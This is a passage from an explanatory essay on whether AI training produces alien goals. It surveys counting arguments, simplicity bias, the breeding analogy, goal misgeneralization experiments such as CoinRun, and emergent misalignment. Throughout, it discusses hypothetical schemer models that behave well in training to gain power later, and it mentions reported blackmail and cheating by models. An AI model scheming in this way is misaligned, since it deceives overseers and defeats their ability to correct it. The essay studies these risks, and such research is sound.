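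*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay responding to the book, develops the idea with dogs. Humans bred dogs to get along with people, so the essay judges dogs by how well they do that, not by how well they spread their genes. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that gradient descent should work even better, because it adjusts every weight in response to each example, while breeders must wait for a useful mutation or combination of traits.

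The essay is less reassuring about very powerful dogs, because a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humanity with owners who love it and play with it more than we ever could. Breeding has made dogs friendly in homes and on farms, but no breeder has tested how a dog would treat people if it could redesign them. According to the essay, however, breeders would have time to correct the dogs' goals as the animals became more intelligent.

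Some readers complained that the book doesn't answer Christiano's reply, although the chapter on what AIs will want relies heavily on the comparison with natural selection. *Resources for Chapter 4*, the supplement's introduction to that chapter, lists the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers implicitly. That subject is broader than whether deliberate selection could work.

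Harms has since answered part of the objection. He agrees that an intelligent designer's ability to "check, anticipate, and adapt" during training matters, but he doubts that it will be enough, and he doesn't see the companies using it. Evolution failed to prepare humans for condoms because condoms did not exist yet, and developers would have to prepare an AI for technologies that nobody has invented. He imagines a human mind that is copied into a computer and then modifies itself until all it wants is to earn money as an accountant. He claims that practically nothing in a language model's training addresses how to treat such a being.

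One MIRI staff member, speaking personally, gave a different answer based on the colour of tigers. Deer and other prey struggle to tell orange from green, so natural selection hid tigers from their prey but left them bright orange to human eyes. Training might likewise produce the traits developers check for and something strange wherever they don't check. Dog breeders also began with an animal whose nature they knew fairly well, unlike AI developers. But tigers are well hidden from deer. If training works the same way, developers will get the behaviour they select for, and showing that the unplanned traits would be dangerous as well as odd takes a further argument.

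The most serious problem with the breeding analogy is that breeders must be able to see the trait they select for. MIRI argues that you can't learn whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A sufficiently capable AI would know that good behaviour in training preserves its influence, so it would behave well whatever it wanted. Christiano agrees that, for this reason, a very wide range of motives would lead to good performance in training at some level of capability. But he thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance and, if they learn to prevent it, can then find and fix the other problems.

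## The objection that ignorance about training supports no conclusion about goals

MIRI's lottery comparison works only if every goal that fits good behaviour has roughly the same chance of coming out of training, which nobody has shown. Researchers can't yet say which of those goals a training run will produce, but to conclude from this that the goal will probably be alien, they need a way to turn ignorance into probabilities. The traditional way is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we know of nothing that favours one of them. If an AI could end up with any of a million goals, and people could live with ten of them, the principle puts the chance of an acceptable goal at 1 in 100,000. This is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities have it.

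### The cube factory

A puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows what is wrong with the principle. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 10 centimetres, and we know nothing else about it. The chance that the next cube has sides of 5 centimetres or less depends on which measurement we treat as equally likely to take any value in its range.

| Measurement | Full range | Range for cubes with sides of 5 cm or less | Chance |
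|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 10 cm | 0 to 5 cm | 1 in 2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 100 cm² | 0 to 25 cm² | 1 in 4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1,000 cm³ | 0 to 125 cm³ | 1 in 8 |

Each row describes the same cubes, and we are equally ignorant in each. To choose between the answers, we would have to learn something about the factory, such as that a worker sets the side length with a dial.

The same thing happens with an AI's goals. Happy people are a tiny part of the list of everything an AI might want to fill the universe with, but if we ask only whether the AI ends up caring about people, the principle gives even odds. The earlier example with 100 open questions had the same weakness, since its odds changed completely once a single concept determined the answers.

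*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 AI Optimists essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that we should drop the principle of indifference altogether. The principle seems to work for coins and dice only because people make dice to be fair and would stop using coins that weren't. Even for a die, it works only if we count faces. If we count the angles at which a die could come to rest, the principle predicts that dice will regularly balance on a corner.

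Some philosophers would restrict the principle instead. Michael Huemer applies it only to the variable that explains the others. In a factory with a dial, that would be the side length. Belrose and Pope don't accept this view, but they think many people who worry about AI rely on something like it. It would justify counting goals if an AI stored its goal in a separate slot and used general-purpose planning machinery to pursue whatever was there. They doubt that training builds such systems, because a planner that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current one. A network can do better by specializing.

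Belrose and Pope go further, and say that an AI's goal is only our summary of how it behaves. They discuss a puzzle about frogs raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots catch the same food in a pond where the dots are usually flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope answer that there need be no exact fact about what the frog is aiming for, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is less reassuring for an AI that could change its own situation, since it might create many more cases like that of a frog facing black dots that aren't flies. Some behaviour is also hard to explain without a goal that comes first, such as booking a flight to New York, which people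 usually do because they already want to be there.

### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The essay replied to Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to help it get power later. His example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. To do well, a model that isn't scheming has to want something quite specific, such as gold coins, the reward itself or something closely tied to one of them. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the current task, because collecting coins now would keep it in a position to pursue that goal later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn a high reward.

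According to the strict counting argument, this means training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rely on the argument, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any model. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. Bob's town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. If we don't know which cuisine he likes, we may be tempted to spread our guesses over cuisines rather than individual restaurants.

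Carlsmith also points out that selection can quickly favor one kind of goal even when another kind vastly outnumbers it. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals. Overcoming that ratio would take only about 100 extra steps, and a very large training run may have more than a million.

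Carlsmith is moved instead by what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn a high reward, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't select a schemer. This version doesn't weight the possibilities equally, but their number still matters. For example, a model might in principle behave well in training because it wanted the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith sees no need to take that seriously, because it is one odd motive among very many. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him talk about it so much.

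A schemer's goal doesn't have to be alien, since it could be money or fame. But we can argue for alien goals in the same two ways. The strict version is that most goals compatible with good behaviour are inhuman, so the AI's goal almost certainly will be too. The hazy version is that there are many ways to get an inhuman goal, so we shouldn't dismiss the possibility.

### A parody about overfitting

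Belrose and Pope's main objection is that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and gets every training photograph right. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways it could label 100 new photographs, all compatible with its perfect record in training. Only one of these is fully right, and fewer than one in 10²³ gets even half the photographs right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would get about ten right, no better than guessing. In fact, trained networks label most new photographs correctly.

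AI Optimists' essay gives the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. The network learned to add, even though the share of these functions that get over half of the new problems right was too small for the software used in the essay to calculate.

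Networks can represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right but do badly on new ones. These networks were nearly perfect in training but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would have scored 50% and ordinary training reached 98.5%. Their weights were also quite close to those of the good network, so ordinary training had avoided many bad solutions.

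Belrose and Pope think the parody refutes the hazy argument too, since there also seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody doesn't support a number that low, because losing our only reason to expect something doesn't give us a reason to rule it out. Their figure has to rest on their separate and much briefer remarks about what networks learn easily.

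A narrower criticism is that the strict argument is wrong to count functions, meaning records of what a network would do with every input. Training searches through settings of the weights, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. To predict what training will produce, we would need to know how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, and nobody can calculate that for a future system. On this view, anyone who became more worried because of the strict argument should drop that added worry. They might still worry about systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own, which this criticism doesn't cover.

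### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith accepts that the hazy argument would have led people to take overfitting seriously before they had any evidence about it, and he thinks that would have been reasonable. Suppose Bob's town has many more cinemas than golf courses, but we learn that he went golfing last week. We were wrong to expect a trip to the cinema, but this tells us little about where he eats. Carlsmith also asks what his critics would say about a murder with no clues in a town of 1,000 people. It seems natural to give each resident around a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, and anyone who rejects indifference altogether needs to explain why.

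The comparison with Bob makes the parody look weaker than it is, because golf was a single surprise. Counts of this kind have been wrong about neural networks across a wide range of tasks, so we should trust them less when we apply them to networks. But Carlsmith is right that the evidence doesn't yet favour safe goals. To show that it does, his critics would need to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Behaving alike on training examples and new ones can't be that property, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both cases.

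Another reply is that networks avoid overfitting because people worked out how to prevent it. Anyone who tried to train networks before then would have run into the problem, and we may be at that early stage with goals today. This reply is partly right. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks never generalize worse than narrow ones, the opposite of what the strict argument predicts, but they add in a footnote that this holds when engineers adjust the starting weights and the learning rate to the network's width in a particular way. Somebody had to discover that method. However, Goldstein's team had to deliberately train for failure to get networks that failed so completely.

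Engineers could also detect overfitting by testing the network on examples kept out of training, and they changed their methods if it did badly. A similar approach has worked for at least one simple goal. A commenter on the essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. The researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels. Many bizarre rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent learned the intended one. However, the agent was far too simple to work out that it was in training and hide its goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a system that could.

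### Counting programs by their length

Defenders of counting arguments also reply that a correct count would have predicted that networks generalize. The parody treats all functions as equally likely. They say we should count the programs that could produce each function, and simple functions have many more such programs.

Suppose a network's weights can hold a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. One program stores the training examples in a table that takes up 4 million bits. The other 4 million can be anything, so there are 2⁴ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ such programs. Another program contains the real rule, which takes only 10,000 bits and leaves 7,990,000 free. Programs that contain the rule therefore outnumber those that store the examples by 2³ ⁹⁹⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ to one. In general, if the shortest program for a behaviour is *k* bits long, roughly 2⁻ᵏ of all programs produce that behaviour, so each extra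 bit halves the share.

Steven Byrnes applied this to goals in a reply to AI Optimists. There are many possible goals like "aardvark" and "abacus" but only one "helpfulness", so counting favours the odd goals. We can make the same point about program length. A program that takes whatever random bits come next as its goal is shorter than one that has to spell out helpfulness. Byrnes thinks good performance in training wouldn't rule out any of these goals, because a capable enough AI would give the right answers whatever its goal was. He accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if such scheming is impossible for some other reason. He also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which makes deception less likely, though perhaps only slightly.

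This saves counting arguments from the parody, but their conclusion now depends on how many bits it takes to specify each goal inside a trained network, which in turn depends on the concepts the network already has. No one has shown that gradient descent selects networks as if it were drawing programs at random. Even some defenders of counting arguments agree that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to do the count properly.

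Another participant in the discussion questioned whether this is still a counting argument. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Once some possibilities are much more probable than others, we learn little by counting them. A defender answered that we can weight the count by probability, and that the unwanted ways of generalizing still far outweigh the wanted ones. That may be true, but it is a claim about which solutions networks tend to reach, and researchers need evidence about networks to support it.

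### Whether training draws minds at random

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), compares MIRI's reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists calculate that a working protein has perhaps one chance in 10⁷⁷ of assembling at random, and conclude that evolution can't have produced it. But evolution builds on existing proteins. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so one could evolve from the other fairly easily. In the same way, AI developers start with human data and existing models, and each new system resembles the last. They never draw from the space of all possible minds, which would give them an untrained network that produces noise.

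Gyges cites Yudkowsky's writing to support the comparison. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that any claim about all the minds a trillion bits could specify has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a fair objection to the claim that all intelligent minds must be kind, but it isn't evidence about the minds that developers will build. In 2013, MIRI warned on its website about what a superintelligence with a randomly generated set of preferences would do. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it.

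The comparison isn't entirely fair to MIRI, whose account of how crude drives form in training doesn't depend on random draws. But that account supports the claim that an AI will have some unintended drives much better than the claim that its goals will almost certainly be unacceptable. For the second claim, MIRI still needs something like the count. Gyges's argument has a similar gap. He shows that training doesn't pick minds at random, but not whether the minds it reaches are safe, and he says himself that AI is not inherently safe.

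Some defenders accept that there is no single correct way to describe the space of goals, but argue that almost any description will give friendly goals a tiny share unless we deliberately build human values into it. Their opponents reply that this counts descriptions instead of goals. They add that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that natural selection has difficulty producing legs, because very few of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Nobody knows whether training can produce concern for people as reliably as selection produces legs.

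One defender used openly made-up numbers to illustrate how little the original count may matter. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10 to the power of several thousand. For one built from a model pretrained on human text, he guessed about 20%, rising to perhaps 50% after post-training. His estimate depends almost entirely on what training does.

### Whether anyone could test the thesis

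Some critics say the alien-goals thesis has a worse problem than a bad use of probability, because no observation could show that it is wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They think a theory of how training works ought to make predictions about current systems, though they don't demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

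Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about what it wants, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Many different goals could make an AI act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same about anyone. A coworker might bring in homemade cookies for many reasons, including generosity or a plan to poison the office. Without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly ignore that possibility.

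But our trust in the coworker also rests on what we know about people, including how rarely they poison their colleagues. We have no such record for AIs powerful enough to get away with it, so the comparison assumes the disputed point, that an AI's motives are enough like a person's for our experience of people to apply. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world. A model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying, so the lack of attempts is weak evidence that models don't want to.

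The best reply to the charge of unfalsifiability is that we test theories against each other. Suppose a fire has started in a kitchen where a dog is sitting. One person says the fire will spread and kill the dog, and another says it will spread but the dog will survive. Both expect the room to get hotter, so a rising temperature can't settle their disagreement, though it does count against a third person who said the fire would go out. Likewise, people who expect an AI catastrophe made different predictions from those who thought AI would stay a passive tool. Their predictions differ much less from those of a critic who also expects powerful, goal-directed AI but thinks it will turn out well, and if that makes the pessimist's view unfalsifiable, the same is true of the critic's.

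That defence works only if both sides make claims that could be wrong. Someone who says that the sky is green, or that it isn't, can be wrong, but someone who says it may or may not be green can't be. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares are in this last position, because the two didn't foresee that today's language models would be so easy to make friendly and then said their theory had allowed for it all along. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but people who are very confident of it should be able to explain why.

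We can test what the thesis says about training separately from what it says about superintelligence. No one can safely check in advance what an AI would do once nobody could stop it, but if training regularly leaves models with drives that nobody could have predicted, this should show up in models that exist now. Evidence against the thesis would be researchers listing a model's unintended drives before training it and removing them by varying the training data, as they did with the coin. If new training methods kept producing drives that nobody had listed, that would support the thesis. S.K. offers one candidate, the fascination with spirals that some users noticed in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Barnett and colleagues think the misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating, looks distinctly human.

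### What ignorance does allow us to conclude

Someone who knows nothing about the cube factory shouldn't be sure whether the next cube will be small or large. If we are equally ignorant about training, we can't justify near-certainty that an AI's goals will be alien, or Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% for scheming. Either estimate would require knowing which goals training favours. The hazy argument still holds in a modest form, because its conclusion is only that we should take a possibility seriously until we have a good reason not to.

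Some people would go further and refuse to give any probability, but this is hard to keep up when they have to make a choice. Suppose someone offers you a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity, and you would owe them one cent if it didn't. Assuming the debt could be collected, almost anyone would accept, which suggests that they think survival is not absurdly unlikely. But that still leaves a wide range of possible probabilities. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to Barnett and colleagues, agrees with them that a theory of deep learning should make testable predictions about earlier systems. Its author remains worried about AI, but is wary of high probabilities of doom because the experts disagree so much.

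Given this much uncertainty, people disagree about who has the burden of proof. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and says that nobody should build it until the risk is negligible. On this view, developers must show that their systems are safe even if critics can't show that alien goals are likely. Barnett and colleagues put the burden on those who predict disaster. They expect AI to pass through many intermediate levels of power, where developers can find and fix problems, as engineers did with cars and planes.

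Gyges objects that MIRI has set a standard nobody can meet. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until our understanding has "drastically changed", but according to Gyges it has never said how much change would be enough. He notes that engineers can tell whether a bridge will hold without examining every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. But engineers know how steel and concrete behave under load, and researchers don't yet know as much about how training shapes goals. MIRI could answer him by naming the experimental results that would persuade it to lift the halt. Developers who prefer to test and repair as they go could also say which results would make them stop.

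## The case that networks favour simple solutions, and what it implies for goals

If training doesn't pick goals at random, the best-supported view is that it favours simple functions. This simplicity bias helps explain why networks overfit less than a naive count of the functions that fit their training data would suggest. Both sides of the dispute about alien goals appeal to it. Optimists think "do what people mean" is a simple goal for a model that already understands people, while pessimists think many inhuman goals are simpler still.

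### Why simple functions take up more of the weights

Suppose an artificial neuron has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. If the two weights and the third number can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them make the neuron output no whatever the inputs, and four make it always output yes. Each of the other 11 gives a different rule, such as yes only when both inputs are on. The neuron can therefore compute 13 functions, but a setting picked at random gives one of the two simplest more than half the time.

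The imbalance is far greater in large networks. The training data rules out every function that gets a training example wrong, but among those that remain, simple functions still correspond to many more settings of the weights than complex ones do.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether this explains what training finds. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step.) In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and stopped once it got every image right. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images, for which it could have produced any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers.

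They repeated the training a million times from different random starting weights. A few tens of patterns accounted for 90% of the runs. If all patterns had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. The networks got fewer than 2% of the new images wrong on average.

The researchers then estimated what would happen without gradient descent, if someone drew weights at random until a network fit all the training images. The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability, and the average error was 1.6%, compared with 1.9% for gradient descent. The most likely patterns also tended to be simple, in the sense that small changes to an image rarely changed the network's answer. Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias comes from how weights map to functions, and that gradient descent adds relatively little.

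Nobody could keep drawing random weights until a network happened to fit 10,000 images, so earlier work used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead estimates the result for finite networks. It uses small networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics for counting rare configurations. The table gives the results for the paper's basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would get 10% right.

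| Training images | Typical accuracy with random weights that fit the training images | Accuracy with gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Gradient descent does much better when there is little data, and its advantage usually shrinks as the data grows. This matters for goals because training contains few or no examples of the situations people worry about most, such as an AI with the chance to take power. In those cases the details of the training procedure may matter too, not just the number of settings that produce each goal.

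Simplicity bias also depends on how engineers set up the network. According to Pakman and colleagues, the later study *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) showed that putting networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the bias and made them generalize worse.

### Evidence from larger models

Large models can represent more complicated functions than small ones, but they seem to have a stronger simplicity bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that trained models with more parameters can take less total memory to store than those with fewer. It also describes Goldblum and colleagues' finding that larger language models generate simpler sequences. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar effect of size in models that forecast time series.

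In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple logical rule and a more complex one, then asked about a case where the rules gave different answers. GPT-4's answers followed the simple rule. When only the complex rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with the complex rule. This shows how the model uses examples in a prompt, not how training shapes its weights.

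Researchers can also measure a language model's complexity directly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) studied models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It found that a theoretical measure of a model's complexity closely tracked how precisely researchers had to store its weights to keep its predictions from getting much worse. But this measure covers the whole model, including everything it knows about chemistry and French. No one has used such a measure to find out how much of a model's complexity comes from a goal.

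### The agent that learned to run right

The best-known evidence about goals comes from a much smaller system, the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained this agent on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

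When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and a higher share improved it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make agents collect coins anywhere.

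People who expect alien goals point out that the agent learned the wrong goal even though nothing was wrong with the reward. The great variety of levels didn't prevent this, because the levels never varied in the way that mattered. Because the agent stayed competent, a more powerful system with the same fault could do a lot of damage.

Their critics answer that the agent learned roughly the simplest goal that fitted its training, rather than one of the many bizarre goals that also fitted. Anyone who looked at the levels could have guessed what might go wrong, and changing a few of them largely fixed the problem.

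Both readings are fair, but the second depends partly on how easy the game was to understand. Langosco's team knew what to vary because they had put the coin at the end themselves, but they still needed another experiment to find out what the agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for the end wall rather than just moving right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward rated positions just before the wall highest. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even this small system had no single wrong goal.

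A small change to the training levels doesn't always work well either. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent did better as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

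They suggest two reasons why a substitute goal may be easier to learn than the intended one. The substitute may rely on simpler features, as running right does, or it may give the agent something to aim for more often. The agent that collected keys instead of opening boxes is an example of the second, because it found keys more often than chances to use them.

### How more data changes the simplest solution

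Simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a shortcut, but it can also stop a network from learning something too elaborate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call it "a double-edged sword". They treat learning as compression. To send someone the answers to a set of examples, you could send a rule for predicting them, plus corrections wherever the rule is wrong or uncertain. A network acts roughly as if it were looking for the shortest message overall:

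total length = length of the rule + number of examples × average length of the corrections

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to write down and needs half a bit of corrections per example. The intended rule takes 1,100 bits and needs a tenth of a bit per example. An elaborate rule that also exploits every quirk of the data takes 11,100 bits and needs no corrections. These invented figures show how the shortest message changes as the data grows.

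| Number of examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Elaborate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600 bits** | 1,200 bits | 11,100 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | **2,100 bits** | 11,100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 bits | 101,100 bits | **11,100 bits** |

The intended rule gives the shortest message only between 2,500 and 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. The networks could also use the digit's colour, which was an easy but unreliable clue, or tiny watermarks, which were a better clue but required memorizing many patterns. The features the networks used changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicted.

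We can apply the same reasoning to an assistant that learns from human ratings. With little training, it may learn the shortcut of sounding confident, and with more it may learn to be honest. But an assistant that exploits the raters' regular mistakes will score higher still, and with enough training the extra score could outweigh the extra complexity. On this account, a preference for simplicity favours honesty over exploiting those mistakes only up to a certain amount of training, so developers would also have to correct the ratings. This argument extrapolates from image classifiers, and nobody knows where a large language model would fall in the table.

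### Why simplicity might favour human goals

Optimists argue that a goal such as "do what people mean" could have a very short description, however complicated human values are, because the description only has to refer to concepts the model already learned in pretraining.

Carlsmith made rough estimates of how many parameters a more complex goal would take up, while examining whether simplicity favours schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later. He first assumed that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each would then take up about a million parameters at most, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer wouldn't save even that much, because it would also need to understand honesty to pass as honest. It would save only the extra parameters needed to pursue a concept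 the model already has.

To estimate how many bits a model needs to point to a goal, Carlsmith imagined a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. Each could have a 50-bit label, so pointing to an average one shouldn't take more than 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, the simplest possible schemer would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the details, but he thinks the real differences are probably very small.

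Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training works. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if gradient descent selected networks as if it were drawing programs at random, a goal that took 50 more bits to specify than its rival would be about a quadrillion times less likely, and the optimistic argument would work only if the intended goal were among the very simplest. Nobody knows which way of judging the difference is more accurate.

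Some evidence suggests that models learn general concepts even when narrow ones would be enough. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned a general representation of obedience. "Follow instructions" may also be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", because it leaves out a restriction.

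Training on harmful examples can have a similar effect. Language models trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, began giving stereotypically evil answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. Researchers got the narrow solution by penalizing changes to the model's behaviour in other areas, according to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the work. The general solution was more stable and more efficient.

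That is bad news about this kind of training, but it partly supports the optimists' account of concepts. The models seem to have had a general idea of bad behaviour that people would recognize, and it seems to have been easier for them to learn to use that idea than to learn a special rule for medicine. However, experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the result, so knowing that networks favour simple solutions wasn't enough for them to work out which solution would be simple. The effect may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. Differences in the length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once.

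### Whether different minds learn the same concepts

The optimistic argument works only if the model's concept of what people mean is close enough to ours. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about them that matters to someone across the room. Wentworth thinks much of the world can be summarized this way, and that very different minds will find the same summaries because those are the useful ones. If he is right, an AI's concept of a tree would be much like ours, and perhaps its concept of a promise would be too.

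In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, they suggested that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, because all of them are approaching the true structure of the world. They tested this by checking whether different models represent the same items as similar. For example, if a vision model represents a photograph of a cat as similar to one of a dog, a language model might do the same with the captions.

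Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, retested the idea. Large models can get high similarity scores just because of their size, so the researchers worked out what scores they would get by chance and corrected for this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that their correction largely removed the trend toward greater similarity on measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Larger models still agreed more about which items were nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies disagree about convergence partly because their measures test different kinds of agreement.

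Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found that models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity while trained models scored 0.612. It concludes that the models perceive their inputs in a similar way but reason about them differently, much as mammals have similar early visual systems but very different ways of making decisions. It used one of the measures that Gröger's team found unreliable without correction, so the exact numbers may not mean much. But if its conclusion is right, the models differ most in how they reason, which is the part that matters for goals.

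Two networks with identical internal structure might still represent different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence isn't enough to settle what a representation is about. Fodor's frog illustrates the problem, because it could be aiming at flies or at small black dots. Similarly, every language model might learn the same concept from our writing about honesty, but that concept might be sounding honest. The evidence for shared concepts is also strongest for what images and sentences have in common, and it gives us much less reason to expect agreement about what counts as a good life.

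### Why simplicity might favour alien goals

The simplest argument on the other side is that hydrogen is much simpler to specify than human flourishing. If training strongly favours simple goals, and a schemer can pass training with any goal, training might produce an AI that wants to maximize hydrogen.

Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction. It implies that a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up wanting hydrogen, which had nothing to do with its training. He thinks the path training takes probably matters, so a model is more likely to pursue something that came up along the way. Defenders of the argument could say that training makes such concepts simpler to pursue, but it would do the same for the intended goal and the reward, which come up constantly in training.

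Simplicity might also make a goal more ambitious. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions until Friday", and "collect gold" may likewise be simpler than "collect gold in this game". Ngo and colleagues think a preference for simple goals could therefore give an AI goals that apply over long periods and in unprecedented situations. An AI with an ordinary goal could become dangerous because training left out the limits that people take for granted.

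Another difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language used to describe something, as Armstrong and Mindermann noted. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the choice of language is therefore an assumption about which models are likely to be good. A goal that takes a paragraph to explain in English might use very little of a network's capacity, and the reverse could also be true.

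In one of Langosco's maze experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A person asked to find the line might well have chosen the red one, but for this network colour mattered more than shape. Colour is a familiar concept, but a large model may also have concepts for which people have no words, and a goal built from one of those could be simple for the model and incomprehensible to us.

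### The premise that decides between them

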